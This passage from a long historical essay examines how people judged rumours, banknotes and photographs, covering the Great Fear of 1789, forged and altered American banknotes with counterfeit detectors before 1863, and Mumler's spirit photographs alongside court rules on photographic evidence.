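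This is good evidence against purely local demand, but printers sold books across the region. If books travelled so easily that distance from the press made no difference, orders could also have come from far away. A better test would use something that changed the supply of the book but not the demand for it, such as the sudden death of a printer who had been preparing an edition.

Officials did use the book. Nuremberg's council consulted it in 1489, and in the early 1580s the authorities in Trier cited it to justify their trials. Nobody can say whether they would have held the same trials without it. Overall, the evidence modestly supports Harari's view that print fed the witch hunts, but suggests that the example of other towns mattered more.

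### How the trials ended

Sceptics also printed books. The physician Johann Weyer argued in 1563 that many supposed witches were deluded or ill, and the Jesuit Friedrich Spee argued in 1631 that torture would make almost anyone confess. Some of the worst German witch hunts took place between these two books, so access to the counterargument wasn't enough to prevent them.

Changes in the courts did more. In 1611 the Spanish inquisitor Alonso de Salazar began investigating claims of witchcraft in the Basque country. He took testimony from about 1,800 people, many of them children. He questioned supposed participants in the same gatherings separately and compared their answers. He also had their alleged magic ointments tested, and they proved harmless. He found no evidence of a single real act of witchcraft. The Inquisition adopted stricter rules of evidence in 1614, and its own courts almost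 entirely stopped executing people for the crime. In France, the high court in Paris began reviewing lower courts' death sentences for witchcraft and overturned many of them.

Salazar's inquiry is an excellent example of discernment because he looked for ways the accusations could be wrong. But he was one trained official with the power to change the rules. Many of the judges who stopped convicting people still believed in witches but had come to doubt that a court could identify them. Ordinary people's beliefs changed more slowly. In 1751, well after Parliament had abolished the crime of witchcraft, a crowd at Tring in Hertfordshire killed an old woman named Ruth Osborne because they thought she was a witch.

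### The brigands who never came

In July 1789 bread was scarce in France, and a new National Assembly was challenging the king and the nobility. Parisians stormed the Bastille on 14 July. From 20 July to 6 August, people in much of the country heard that an army of brigands was coming to destroy their crops, burn their houses and kill them. No such army existed, though many hungry vagrants were on the roads. Villagers rang the church bells in alarm. Some families buried their valuables and fled, while others collected what weapons they had.

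In *The Great Fear of 1789* (1932), the historian Georges Lefebvre showed that the panic had spread in chain reactions from a few starting points. People at the time thought it had broken out everywhere at once, and many took this as proof that somebody had planned it. *The Phenomenon of the Great Fear*, Wilson's review of the English translation, lists six of the starting points, from Nantes on 20 July to Ruffec on 28 July. Lefebvre described more than 200 separate fears. Dust from a flock of sheep or the setting sun in the windows of a château could start one.

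### Treating a rumour as an epidemic

Stefano Zapperi and colleagues (2025) used Lefebvre's work for a statistical study in *Nature*. Zapperi told Popular Science (*Rumors spread like viruses. The French Revolution proved it*) that Lefebvre had gathered the archival records with precise dates and places. The team plotted these places on maps of the roads of the time and used the dates to work out how the rumour had probably moved. If one town panicked on 27 July and the next town along the road on 28 July, the first is a likely source for the second. Joining many such pairs produces a transmission network.

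They then fitted an infectious-disease model, which two of them describe in *Epidémiologie de la Grande Peur* (Parent and Bastidon, 2025). Each place in the model is in one of four states and can catch the rumour again after recovering from it. They also compared the places with records of population, literacy, wheat prices and land law, as epidemiologists do when looking for risk factors.

The rumours moved about 45 km a day along the roads and peaked on 30 July, according to *How rumours in the French Revolution's Great Fear spread like a disease*, Scimex's press release for the study. Populous towns with higher literacy and income were more likely to panic, as were towns where wheat was expensive. About 40% of the affected places were near a postal relay station, where riders changed horses. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of unaffected places were near one.

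The speed suggests that most of the news did not travel by fast post. According to *The Two Great Fears of 1789* (Elster, 2010), news from Paris reached Lyon in two days. The road is more than 450 km long, so a rumour moving at 45 km a day would have taken about ten days. Lefebvre estimated a speed of about four kilometres an hour, a walking pace that covers 45 km in about eleven hours, although he also described the news travelling through the night. People apparently carried the alarm from village to village on foot or on horseback, with some help from letters. Print played a small part, so the Great Fear can show how people judged urgent news but not how cheap printing affected their judgement.

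The reconstruction also depends on which places kept records, because Lefebvre could list a panic only if someone wrote about it and the document survived. Towns with more literate people, more officials and better roads would have left more documents, so they may look more prone to panic than they were. Parent and Bastidon find in their new account that the fears mainly followed valleys, whereas Wilson reports that in Lefebvre's account they often avoided the usual channels, such as river valleys, and sometimes crossed mountains.

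### Literacy did not protect towns

Parent and Bastidon present the finding on literacy as a spectacular refutation of the political theorist Jon Elster, who they say blamed uneducated peasants prone to wild rumours. But Elster's 2010 paper cites work by the historical sociologist John Markoff that, contrary to their finding, suggests there were fewer panics in more literate areas. Markoff thought people used to handling documents might have weakened a mistaken rumour. The two findings may differ because they rest on different sets of places, and neither shows whether the people who could read were the ones who believed the rumours.

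Some educated people believed the rumour. Tackett (2004), in *La Grande Peur et le complot aristocratique sous la Révolution française*, describes a notary at Luzech, in the south-west, who heard that 40,000 brigands were approaching by two roads. He reasoned that mere brigands could not coordinate so well, concluded that they must be two invading armies, and told his friends and neighbours. He treated the two reports as independent, but both probably came from the same rumour arriving by different routes. His otherwise sound reasoning made the story worse by turning brigands into armies.

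The usual ways of checking news also broke down. Elster, drawing on Lefebvre, explains that expressing doubt was risky, because a sceptic who refused to prepare a defence might look like an accomplice trying to lull the village. Messengers took offence at disbelief and spread malicious gossip about the doubters. Refugees exaggerated the danger to avoid being called cowards. In a 1703 panic that Lefebvre compared with the Great Fear, armed men who came to help a neighbouring village were mistaken for the enemy, which seemed to confirm the alarm.

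In Lefebvre's account, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Great Fear of 1789*, the authorities themselves frequently spread the fear. Elster adds that in many towns officials were glad to blame unknown brigands for violence by local people. Trusting the magistrate over gossip at the inn therefore might not protect a villager from false reports.

### Was the panic a rational response?

Zapperi told Popular Science that the Great Fear was "a rational response to the socio-economic conditions present at the time". Parent and Bastidon explain the team's reasoning. The rumour spread where people had more to lose, and attacks on châteaux were most common where a lord had to produce written titles to keep his rights over the land. Peasants in those areas could free themselves of dues by burning the papers. In Brittany, the law gave them nothing to gain by doing so. The researchers conclude that the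 peasants knew the law and acted on it, and that the Great Fear was a political act against feudalism.

The argument about land titles is a persuasive explanation of why people burned documents, but a much less persuasive one of why they believed in brigands. A peasant could have an excellent reason to burn a lord's papers without having a good reason to think that 40,000 bandits were on the road. Most of the other risk factors don't explain the belief either, since measles also spreads faster through crowded towns on busy roads.

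Tackett argues that panics and revolts were different movements. People who panicked feared unknown enemies from outside, while people who revolted were angry with particular lords they knew. The areas in revolt were perhaps a tenth the size of those that panicked, and the panic often bypassed them. In many places nobles led the village defence, which is hard to explain if the villagers were rising against them. Fewer than 20 people died, according to Popular Science.

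A better argument for the villagers' good sense is that ringing a bell and standing guard for a night took little effort, whereas losing the harvest could mean starvation. Someone who thought there was only a 5% chance of an attack might still have taken part. Joining the guard is therefore weak evidence of belief, as the donations to Henry's widow were. But some people buried their valuables and ran away, which suggests they were more than 5% sure.

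Lefebvre argued that many local scares became a national panic because people believed in an "aristocratic plot", in which nobles were paying brigands to ruin the harvest and starve the common people. Tackett finds good evidence of this belief in Paris but very little in accounts written in the provinces during the panic. Most of those accounts describe ordinary criminals, though in border regions people feared an invading foreign army. He suggests that people were mainly afraid of anarchy, because royal officials had gone into hiding or left their posts after the Bastille fell.

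Loewenberg also blames the loss of authority, and contrasts the affected areas with Brittany, where competent local councils gave people a sense of order. This plausibly explains Brittany's relative calm, but Parent and Bastidon point to its land law and the sea, and one region is too little evidence to tell which of these mattered most.

### How the fear ended

The spread of the panic peaked on 30 July and was already falling fast when the National Assembly voted to abolish feudal privileges on the night of 4 August. The panic ended on about 6 August. News from Paris took four days to reach Marseille, so people in the far south could not have heard of the vote by then. These dates do not fit Parent and Bastidon's view that the mobilisation faded because it had achieved its aim. Elster makes a similar point about the attacks on lords' property, which on Markoff's figures had subsided before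 news of the decrees could have reached the provinces.

An epidemic also declines when it runs out of new people to infect, and by August the rumour had reached most of the places it could. Each scare was also easy to disprove, because the brigands were supposed to arrive within hours and did not come. The *Protocols* gave no dates, so it could not be tested this way.

People then had to explain their fright, and not all of them concluded that they should be more careful with rumours. Tackett reports that people in the Ain, in eastern France, decided that somebody had played a bad joke on them. A judge in Brive recorded that some people there blamed the nobility, others the English, and most a few lords at court. In parts of the Viennois and the Vivarais, in the south-east, peasants decided that their lords must have started the rumour, and attacked or burned their châteaux. Elster quotes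 Lefebvre as saying that the revolutionaries took the panic as proof of an aristocratic plot, while Kirkus Reviews notes that the aristocracy blamed the Third Estate, the representatives of the commoners. This is partisan belief, since each side used the same false alarm as evidence against the other.

Suspicion of this kind outlasted the panic. Tackett thinks fear of aristocratic plots was probably much greater in the years after 1789 than during the Great Fear. New panics about invading troops broke out in June 1791, after the king tried to flee the country. In September 1792, with a Prussian army advancing on Paris, a rumour spread that the city's prisoners were plotting to break out and massacre its people. Crowds went to the prisons and killed more than a thousand prisoners.

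## Market prices: American banknotes before 1863

An American shopkeeper before the Civil War who guessed wrong about a banknote could lose its full value, whereas most villagers who guessed wrong about the brigands of 1789 lost a night's sleep. The shopkeeper also had to guess again with the next customer. Brokers published prices for notes from distant or doubtful banks, so historians can see how far traders trusted each bank.

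Each note was a private bank's promise to pay a fixed sum, such as five dollars, in gold or silver coin to anyone who brought it to the counter, and people passed the notes around in place of coin. A note could be a forgery, or it could be a genuine promise from a bank that was unable or unwilling to pay. A bank's empty promise resembles a false report, and traders handled it quite differently from a forged note.

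### Why American notes were easy to forge

State-chartered banks issued most paper money, with little federal control. Stephen Mihm's *Accept No Imitations* (Commonplace, 2004) counts 1,562 such banks by 1860. Each bank chose the size, colour and pictures of its own notes. The pictures ranged from Archimedes to Santa Claus, and more than 10,000 kinds of note were circulating by the late 1850s. The phrenologist George Coombe wrote in 1841 that knowing the value of banknotes had become a science "nearly as extensive and difficult as Entomology or Conchology".

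Improvements in engraving also helped forgers. The inventor Jacob Perkins thought he could defeat them with elaborate steel plates, which he described in 1806. *Bank note reporters and counterfeit detectors* (Dillistin, 1949) explains the method that grew out of his work. An engraver cut a picture into soft steel, hardened it, and pressed a soft steel roller over it, so that the picture stood out on the roller. The roller was then hardened and used to press the picture into any number of new plates. Every copy was as sharp as the original, and a firm could sell the same picture of a ship or blacksmith to many banks. But anyone who got hold of the dies or plates could also make perfect copies, and Mihm notes that quite a few counterfeiters never bothered to engrave imitations.

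Altering notes was easier still. According to a register published in 1859, nearly 4,000 fraudulent notes were in circulation, but only a little over 200 were engraved imitations of real notes, and few of those were good. Most of the rest had started as well-engraved notes of banks that later failed. A forger erased the failed bank's name and town and put in those of a sound bank. Notes of the Central Bank of Tennessee became notes of the Central Bank of Cherry Valley, New York, although they still showed soldiers sheltering behind cotton bales at the Battle of New Orleans. Anyone who compared an altered note with a genuine one would have spotted the fraud at once, but few people outside Cherry Valley had a genuine one.

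### How much of the money was fake

Mihm cites an 1862 count of 5,902 kinds of bogus note. Others at the time guessed that fakes made up a tenth, a quarter or even half of the paper money in circulation.

All these figures are weak. The count covers kinds of forgery, not individual notes, so a forgery that fooled two people counts the same as one that fooled thousands. The fractions come with no explanation of how they were calculated, and their fivefold range suggests guesswork. Some writers on forgery also gained from alarming numbers, because they sold guides to forged notes or were campaigning against paper money. The Baltimore editor Hezekiah Niles, who blamed the "paper system" for ruining the nation's morals, guessed in 1819 that about 10,000 people worked at swindling the public with bad notes.

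Counterfeits are very unlikely to have made up half of the paper money in circulation. A Philadelphia writer estimated in 1833 that people made 99 in 100 small payments with paper. If half of that paper had been worthless, a shop taking $100 a week would have lost $50 unless it could pass the fakes on, and ordinary trade could hardly have continued. A counterfeit share of one tenth is harder to rule out. Forgers concentrated on certain banks. Bodenhorn (2023), in *The Extent of the Market for Early American Bank Notes*, finds that a typical bank in Pennsylvania and the six states around it had only one known counterfeit in 1842, while the average was 3.7.

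### A shopkeeper and an unfamiliar note

Suppose that in 1842 a customer offers a Philadelphia grocer a five-dollar note from a bank the grocer doesn't know. The grocer first considers whether the customer is a regular, who can be asked to take back a bad note, or a stranger, who will be gone by then. In January of that year, the English traveller Charles Lyell offered several notes as a deposit at a Philadelphia circulating library. The woman in charge checked a pamphlet listing banks and forgeries but was still unsure, and accepted the notes only when Lyell promised to take them back later and pay in cash.

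The grocer then examines the note. A worn and dirty note was more likely to be good than a clean one, because it had evidently been in use for a long time. Dillistin quotes the historian William Graham Sumner, who described merchants holding notes up to the light to look for pinholes. Banks filed notes on slender pins, so many holes suggested that several tellers had accepted the note. The tellers' judgements were partly independent, which made them better evidence than three corantos copied from one letter, though a forger could also make the holes himself. The light might also reveal thin paper where somebody had scraped off a name.

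Next the grocer looks up the bank in a counterfeit detector, a periodical that described forged notes and listed the value of genuine ones. If it lists a 3% discount, the grocer might allow $4.85 for the $5 note. In 1817 the English traveller Henry Fearon tried to buy a pair of 50-cent gloves in Washington with a Philadelphia dollar, and the storekeeper wanted to discount the note by 2.5%. The storekeeper accepted a Baltimore dollar at full value because Baltimore was much nearer. He had no change, so he cut the note in two with scissors and gave half back.

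Finally, the grocer can refuse the note, take it to a bank or broker, or try to pass it to somebody else. In 1816 a judge told a jury that it was "a fatal error" to think that anyone who received a counterfeit had a right to pass it on. In the early 1860s the *New York Times* wrote that every merchant had a pile of counterfeit money. A careful person could therefore avoid a loss by passing a bad note to someone less careful. Some traders also used their knowledge against customers. In 1815 a New York grocer demanded a discount from a wood sawyer on a two-dollar Schenectady note, even though it was as good as the city's own money.

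### Books that listed the fakes

Two Boston newspaper publishers, Gilbert and Dean, brought out an early counterfeit detector in 1806. Readers of the 12-page pamphlet could learn, for example, that the workshop pictured on one Maine bank's ten-dollar note had windows on genuine notes but not on counterfeits. Detectors began to appear regularly in about 1826. The best known was published by John Thompson, a Wall Street broker who entered the business in January 1842, when New York had only two other important detectors. A year's subscription cost from $1 for monthly issues to $5 for two issues a week, and by 1855 Thompson claimed a circulation of 100,000. The number of titles is hard to estimate because readers threw out each issue when the next arrived, and few copies survive. In 1858 a Philadelphia publisher complained that new detectors were "constantly springing up".

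Detectors went out of date quickly. According to the 1859 register, at least ten new altered notes appeared every week, so a monthly detector could be missing about 40 by the end of the month. In 1841, one publisher warned on the cover of its detector that an old copy would only deceive anyone who consulted it.

Some publishers also took bribes. After the Litchfield Bank in Connecticut suspended payment in 1858, investigators heard that it had paid New York detectors $833.66, and that its first owner had agreed to pay them $1,000 "not to blow the bank". A year later police raided a bogus bank in Hartford, Indiana, whose assets included two shirts, a vest and part of a flute. Its proprietor said the backers had paid $1,900 to have a New York detector quote the notes favourably.

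In October 1857 a New York stockbroker sold a bad debt for $100 in notes of the Bentonville Bank in Illinois. The buyer had a banknote detector, published the day before, that listed the notes at a discount of only 1%. A correspondent in Chicago went to look for the bank and found three houses and a grocery store. The bank had occupied the back of the store, and had closed. The correspondent offered $2 for the notes and charged $15 for the trip. The notes were genuine, but the detector's report on the bank was false.

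Good information could also do harm. In 1853 Thompson published facsimiles of bank officers' signatures, and many people observed that these helped counterfeiters more than businessmen, according to the Library Company's *Faking It*. Any published description of a forgery has this drawback, because forgers can use it to correct their work. Warnings could also reduce trust in genuine notes. The Shoe and Leather Bank sued Thompson for reporting that its officers couldn't tell its real $50 and $100 notes from suspected fakes. It complained that people had stopped accepting its notes. The two sides dropped the case in 1865.

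Despite all this, merchants kept buying detectors. A Milwaukee banker recalled that traders considered a detector as necessary as scales. Publishers also had an incentive to stay honest, as the theory of reputation predicts, because they could lose regular subscribers.

### What the discounts measured

Gorton (1996), in *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Note Markets*, used the prices of notes to test whether traders learned which banks to trust. Gorton compared the notes of banks that first issued them between 1838 and 1860, when many states made it much easier to open a bank, with those of otherwise similar banks that had a history of paying their debts. The new banks' notes traded at larger discounts, and for the banks that survived, the extra discount shrank as noteholders saw them pay coin for their notes.

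The extra discount also encouraged people to test new banks. A broker who bought $100 of notes for $95 and took them to the issuing bank would make $5, minus the cost of the trip, if the bank paid. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Debt Markets*, adds that learning became more precise as the telegraph and the railroad spread. This is close to calibrated trust, since prices started low when evidence was scarce and rose as it accumulated. But the learning was done largely by professional brokers, and Bodenhorn cautions that notes did not necessarily trade at the prices brokers published.

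The discount on a solvent bank's notes mainly covered the cost of taking them back to the bank to exchange for coin. For doubtful banks, it also covered the risk that the bank would not pay. In Pittsburgh, Fearon bought Cincinnati notes at 5% off and Louisville notes at 7.5% off. People thought the Louisville banks were just as safe, but anyone who wanted coin for their notes had to travel another 150 miles.

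The discounts barely reflected the risk of forgery. In the appendix to the published version of *The Extent of the Market for Early American Banknotes*, Bodenhorn reports that in March 1850 about 90% of the Philadelphia quotations for New York State banks outside New York City were the same, at 0.75%. Forgers favoured some banks far more than others, so such uniform discounts can't have reflected the risk of forgery.

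A discount is a poor defence against forgery. If a grocer offers 80 cents for a suspicious one-dollar note, an honest customer who knows that it is good will go elsewhere, but a forger will gladly accept, because printing costs so little. The bogus bank in Indiana paid its printer only a quarter of a cent for each dollar of notes. The bigger the discount, the larger the share of fakes among the notes that people bring in. Refusing suspicious notes altogether makes more sense, and there is some evidence that banks did this. Bodenhorn's appendix shows that for each additional known counterfeit of a bank's notes, Pennsylvania banks held about 5% less of that bank's money, after allowing for its distance and the size of its circulation. At that rate, they would have held about 40% less money from a bank with ten known counterfeits than from a similar bank with none. They would have held fewer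 of its genuine notes too, as Bayes' rule suggests they should.

### How far a note travelled

Bodenhorn's main finding is that nobody met more than a small fraction of the ten thousand designs, which were too many for any shopkeeper to remember. After a run on Philadelphia's banks in March 1842, Pennsylvania's legislators asked the state's 48 banks for detailed accounts. Seventeen listed the notes they held by issuing bank. Bodenhorn matched these lists with every bank in Pennsylvania and six neighbouring states and estimated that the chance of holding a bank's notes was about 50% if it was 50 miles away, 20% at 100 miles and less than 10% at 200 miles. Notes followed trade along rivers and canals, so Philadelphia's banks held far more money from Pittsburgh than from New York City, which was much closer.

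Most notes seem to have stayed within about 50 miles of the bank that issued them, where people knew it. In Philadelphia, the average discount on a note from 50 miles away was 0.67%, and the median was zero.

Banks may have refused distant notes or quickly got rid of them, which would make such notes look rarer than they were. Bodenhorn replies that some banks in Indiana let distant notes pile up, in one case to $12,510, before sending them to a broker. The ledger of a grocer who traded in notes at Darien, Connecticut, gives a slightly wider range. By value, half of the 483 notes he accepted came from more than 60 miles away. But people probably brought him the notes they couldn't easily spend, so his ledger probably overstates how far ordinary money travelled.

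A critique published by the Cato Institute disputes the view of some historians that this currency was chaotic. It argues that ordinary people simply refused notes from banks they didn't know. If so, they coped with forgery mainly by judging the source of a note, and didn't need to become experts on engraving. This practice was hard on honest strangers. In the 1830s a traveller from Virginia had to accept $88 in Kentucky money for a $100 Tennessee note, and later spent two days stuck in Winchester changing money. Notes he had received in change at a Maryland tavern were refused a hundred yards from its door.

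### Taking a note without believing in it

People also took notes they had good reason to doubt. Mihm argues that the system worked partly because so many people "were willing to suspend disbelief" and accept worthless paper in the course of business. Coin was scarce, so refusing a doubtful note often meant losing the sale. The US mint struck less than $19 million in gold and silver between 1793 and 1820, when the economy produced about $350 million a year. A congressman recalled in 1894 that his father, a Philadelphia merchant, had to take bad money or lose his customers.

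Someone who accepted a note didn't have to believe it was genuine, only that the next person would take it. A grocer who took a doubtful one-dollar note for goods that had cost him 80 cents came out ahead on average if the chance of passing it on was better than 80%, even if the note was almost certainly fake. Many fakes that seem to have fooled people may not have, so the number in circulation is a poor measure of how well people could spot them. However, Mihm's claim is a judgement about the whole period, and nobody has counted how often people knowingly took bad notes.

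### How individual vigilance ended

The federal government took over the currency to pay for the Civil War. It began issuing its own notes, the greenbacks, in 1861, and a law of 1863 allowed banks to get national charters and issue notes backed by government bonds. From 1864 national banks had to accept one another's notes at full value. Many state banks preferred to keep their old charters, so in March 1865 Congress passed a 10% tax on state banknotes. The tax took effect in August 1866 and drove those notes out of circulation. The government also created the Secret Service in 1865 to catch counterfeiters, and Mihm writes that by the early twentieth century it had largely eradicated them.

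The Cato Institute's critique argues that the public didn't need rescuing. Someone who bought every state banknote that banks would accept in October 1863 and sold them to a broker in New York or Chicago would have lost less than 1%. This is good evidence that discounts were no longer much of a nuisance, but weak evidence about forgery, because brokers quoted prices for genuine notes.

Forgery didn't stop in 1866, and Laban Heath was already selling an "infallible" guide to counterfeits that showed specimens of government notes. But people now had only a few designs to learn, and a national police force was looking for the forgers. Before long they barely looked at their money. "We do not much read money any more," Mihm wrote in 2004. The historian Joshua Greenberg, whose work the Cato critique discusses, thinks that Americans lost an important source of knowledge about banking when they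 stopped scrutinising every note. Trust in banknotes is better calibrated now than in 1860, since people accept almost all of them and are almost always right because fakes are rare. Most people would probably be worse at spotting a fake than a grocer of 1860.

### Why money was easier to judge than news

Americans never became good at spotting forged notes. In the early 1860s, the *New York Times* doubted that more than a handful of people could detect every fake at a glance. Traders did learn to judge banks well, and better than readers of the *Protocols* or crowds in Rome judged political news.

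People who accepted banknotes had a reason to check them, because they bore the loss if they were wrong. In 1819 the Bank of the State of Georgia accepted 98 of its own notes after somebody had multiplied their face values by ten. It had a register that would have exposed the fraud, but took 19 days to notice. The Supreme Court ruled in 1825 that a bank "is bound to know its own paper", so the bank lost $6,210. People who believed in the Popish Plot bore no such loss, though others died because of their error. The incentive to check was weaker for small sums, because the holder of a bad note could often pass it on.

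Traders also found out quickly whether they had judged a note correctly, because anyone could take it to the bank named on it, which would either pay or refuse. Brokers did this all the time. Political claims can rarely be tested this way. The rumours of popes' deaths came closest, since everybody eventually learned whether the pope was dead, but the false alarms were years apart.

Prices also helped by letting people trust a bank partially. A broker could buy a new bank's notes at 5% off and change the price the following week, whereas a juror at Oates's trials had to convict or acquit. Prices also gave brokers a reason to ignore politics. Early in 1841, 13 New York banks that issued notes with red backs stopped payment, and Democratic newspapers mocked all red-backed notes as "Red Dogs". F. E. Spinner, cashier of the Mohawk Valley Bank, protested to an editor that the bank could redeem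 more than three-fifths of its notes immediately and that nearly all its stockholders were Democrats. That October, a newspaper's list of red-backed notes showed his bank's notes at a discount of five-eighths of 1%.

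## Courtrooms and newsrooms: faked photographs from 1860 to Photoshop

People could test a doubtful banknote by trying to redeem it at the bank named on it, but to check a photograph they had to study the print or find out who had made it and how. For most of photography's history, courts and newspapers did much of this checking for the public, and both changed their rules over time. It is harder to establish whether viewers became better judges, because few of them recorded what they believed.

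### William Mumler's ghosts

In the early 1860s William Mumler, a Boston photographer, began selling portraits in which a pale figure stood near the sitter. He said the figures were spirits of the dead. The Civil War had put many American families in mourning, and the portraits became popular. According to Getty's *The Man Who Photographed Ghosts*, spiritualists, who believed the dead could contact the living, hailed them as scientific evidence.

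The simplest way to make such a picture was double exposure. Photographers used glass plates coated with light-sensitive chemicals. A photographer could briefly expose a plate to somebody draped in white, then use the same plate for a paying customer. The print would show the customer clearly, along with a faint, transparent figure. *Mumler and Henry Newton's Photographic Association*, Charles Hull's 1869 letter to a trade magazine, describes a subtler method. The photographer Oscar Mason copied a figure onto a small piece of mica, mounted it on a stick and slipped it inside the camera, so that its image fell on the plate along with the sitter's.

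According to National Geographic's *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'*, a former customer in Boston recognised one of Mumler's spirits as his wife, who was alive. Mumler moved to New York, where a journalist from the *New York World* filed a complaint against him. In 1869 Mumler faced a preliminary hearing for fraud before a police justice named Dowling.

Testimony and arguments took seven days, according to The American Museum of Photography's *The Mumler Mystery*. Several photographers explained how to produce ghosts in a darkroom, and the prosecution showed that the same ghost appeared in pictures from Boston and New York. A spiritualist former judge and a series of customers testified for Mumler, swearing that the pictures were genuine. Some photographers who did not believe in spirits also testified that a ghost had appeared even when they prepared the plates themselves.

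Mason and another photographer, Abraham Bogardus, answered this with an experiment. Mason told about half a dozen people, one of whom understood photography, that he was going to trick them. Bogardus did the same with the showman P. T. Barnum. They all watched the whole process, from cleaning the glass to developing the negative, and none spotted the trick. If people who expect a trick still miss it, a witness who watched Mumler closely and saw nothing wrong provides almost no evidence that he was honest.

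The customers' recognition of their relatives was also weak evidence, because the figures were so dim that they could pass for almost anyone. Hull describes a man who did not recognise his wife's ghost until a believer told him that it looked like her, and who then swore to the likeness. Hull, a photographer, noticed that the shadow on her face fell on the opposite side from the shadow on the man's face, and that her arms hung too low for someone reaching around him with a bouquet. He concluded that the ghost came from an old picture.

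Dowling dropped the charges. Hull reports that Dowling was "morally convinced" of trickery but ruled that the prosecution had not proved how Mumler did it. Hull thought this absurd, since courts convict murderers without knowing which hand they used, and Dowling himself had refused to order the seizure of Mumler's equipment.

The *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" in a column that Habgood-Coote compares with today's warnings about deepfakes. The writer imagined a picture of the famous preacher Henry Ward Beecher in a woman's embrace, and worried that such pictures would confuse future historians. The *World* had started the case and had a reason to stress the danger, but the danger was real. By May 1869, anyone who read the New York papers could have known that photographs might be faked.

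The publicity hurt Mumler, and he never recovered from the $3,000 cost of his defence, but he went back to photographing spirits. Abraham Lincoln's widow sat for him in about 1872. Three years later Édouard Buguet, who sold similar pictures, confessed in a Paris court, and the police produced the dummy heads he had used as ghosts. Even so, several of his customers insisted that they had recognised their relatives. Half a century after Mumler, Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, was fooled by ghost photographs. He was also fooled by pictures of fairies that two young cousins had made with cut-outs, as Warburton recalls in *The photographs worth far more than a thousand words*.

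### A witness behind every picture

Photographs first reached the US Supreme Court in *Luco v. United States* (1859), when lawyers used photographic copies of signatures and seals to show that a land grant was forged. *Ocular Proof* (Carter, 2010) follows how courts treated photographs from then on. Some judges were enthusiastic. In 1874 Pennsylvania's chief justice compared the camera to the eye and said photography was so familiar that courts had to accept it. Georgia's chief justice went further in 1882, when he admitted a picture of a murdered man's slashed throat. He thought it would be more accurate than anyone's memory and asked why "this dumb witness" should not show the truth, according to the magazine *Cabinet*.

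Others were wary. In a dispute over a will worth more than $2 million, photographers for each side presented piles of exhibits that supported opposite conclusions, and a lawyer dismissed them all as "hearsay of the sun". The Supreme Court of Texas ruled in 1877 that photographic copies of documents weren't infallible, and allowed them only when the originals were unavailable.

The rule that prevailed treats a photograph as an illustration of a witness's testimony. In 1881 New York's highest court accepted photographs if other testimony showed that they were good likenesses, though they could still be doubted like any other evidence. In a 1904 treatise that became a standard work, the jurist John Wigmore wrote that a picture is "mere waste paper" without a person to vouch for it. Anyone who knows the scene can do so, not just the photographer, according to the University of Virginia's *Photographic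 Evidence*, a page by the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin.

*Gaining/Losing Perspective on the Law, or Keeping Visual Evidence in Perspective* (Buccafusco, 2004) presents at length Mnookin's explanation of how judges arrived at this rule. Judges reason by analogy, so they compared photographs with maps, paintings and spoken descriptions, which already had rules. Mnookin thinks that judges may also have found photographs threatening because a picture convincing enough to settle the facts by itself would leave little need for a trial.

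Carter puts more weight on forgery and argues that courts became stricter as they learned about manipulation in the 1880s. In 1886 a law journal reprinted an article warning that "the liar may use the sun as a tool". But the New York ruling came five years before that article. Carter also finds that judges at first said little about manipulation, although some had heard testimony about altered pictures in the 1870s. Judging by the dates, the courts' best protection against faked photographs seems to have come about partly for other reasons.

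Requiring a witness to vouch for a photograph still works well against forgers. Someone who wants to use a faked picture in court has to find a witness who will swear to it, face cross-examination and risk a conviction for perjury. Jurors do not have to be good at spotting fakes. American courts have therefore long treated photographs much as Rini fears the public will have to treat video, as evidence that is only as trustworthy as the person vouching for it. The main exception is footage from unattended cameras, such as those in banks, which many courts now accept if somebody can show that the system was reliable.

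Jurors may treat pictures as more than illustrations. In a 1997 experiment that Carter cites, mock jurors who saw gruesome photographs were more likely to convict than those who did not. *The Truthiness of Visual Evidence* (The Jury Expert, 2013) argues that even a picture that proves nothing can make jurors more likely to believe a claim, and that a judge's instructions probably don't fully prevent this.

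### Composites, toy boats and painted skies

Outside the courts, nobody had to swear that a photograph was accurate. The curator Mia Fineman's *Faking It* (2012), which Habgood-Coote draws on, is a history of photographic manipulation from the 1840s onwards. Early plates overexposed the sky, so landscape photographers printed clouds from a second negative and often used the same clouds in several pictures. Portrait studios employed artists to make customers look better in their pictures. By the 1850s retouched prints were so common that photographic societies in London and Paris tried to keep them out of their exhibitions. Other fakes were open jokes, such as postcards of a hunter with rabbits the size of elephants.

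In 1871 the Parisian photographer Eugène Appert published a series on the crimes of the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that the French army had crushed that May. He photographed the real locations and, separately, posed actors. He then replaced the actors' heads with portraits of the people involved, including some he had taken in prison, pasted the figures into the scenes, and painted in smoke and blood. The caption to his picture of the killing of Dominican friars gave the street number and the time, half past four. Communards really had killed the friars, but viewers who took the picture for a genuine photograph would have been wrong to think they had seen the killing itself.

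The number of viewers who made that mistake is unknown. Habgood-Coote wrote in Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (January 2023) that Appert's series seemed to have convinced much of the French public. In the journal article that followed two months later, Habgood-Coote called the matter unclear, but thought that people who knew nothing of photographic tricks probably took the pictures seriously. A historian in the 1930s recognised that the scenes were staged but thought each was a single real photograph.

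Film audiences in 1898 had even less basis for spotting a fake, since hardly anyone could have known what a sea battle looked like on film. Film-makers covered the Spanish-American War with staged cavalry charges and naval battles fought with toy boats. Albert Smith, who helped to make one of the naval films, boasted in a memoir more than 50 years later that it had played to full houses for weeks. That shows only that people paid to see it, and some may have enjoyed it as a re-enactment.

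Newspaper readers saw altered pictures every day. Until the 1880s, printers could not reproduce photographs directly, so engravers copied them by hand and often embellished them. The alterations continued after the technology improved. The engraver Stephen Horgan wrote in 1884 that all photographs were "altered to a greater or lesser degree" before they appeared in a newspaper.

Many newspaper readers apparently preferred illustrations that were partly invented. *I believe in faking* (Tucher, 2017) describes an 1897 exhibition of newspaper drawings in San Francisco, where crowds paid well for the originals. The *New York Herald* no longer routinely sent artists out with its reporters, and expected the artists to work out what an event had looked like. Tucher argues that experienced readers were used to newspapers that mixed news with jokes, serials and tall tales, and could generally tell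 which was which. This is plausible, but Tucher infers it from what newspapers printed, and only some readers were experienced.

### How "fake" became an insult

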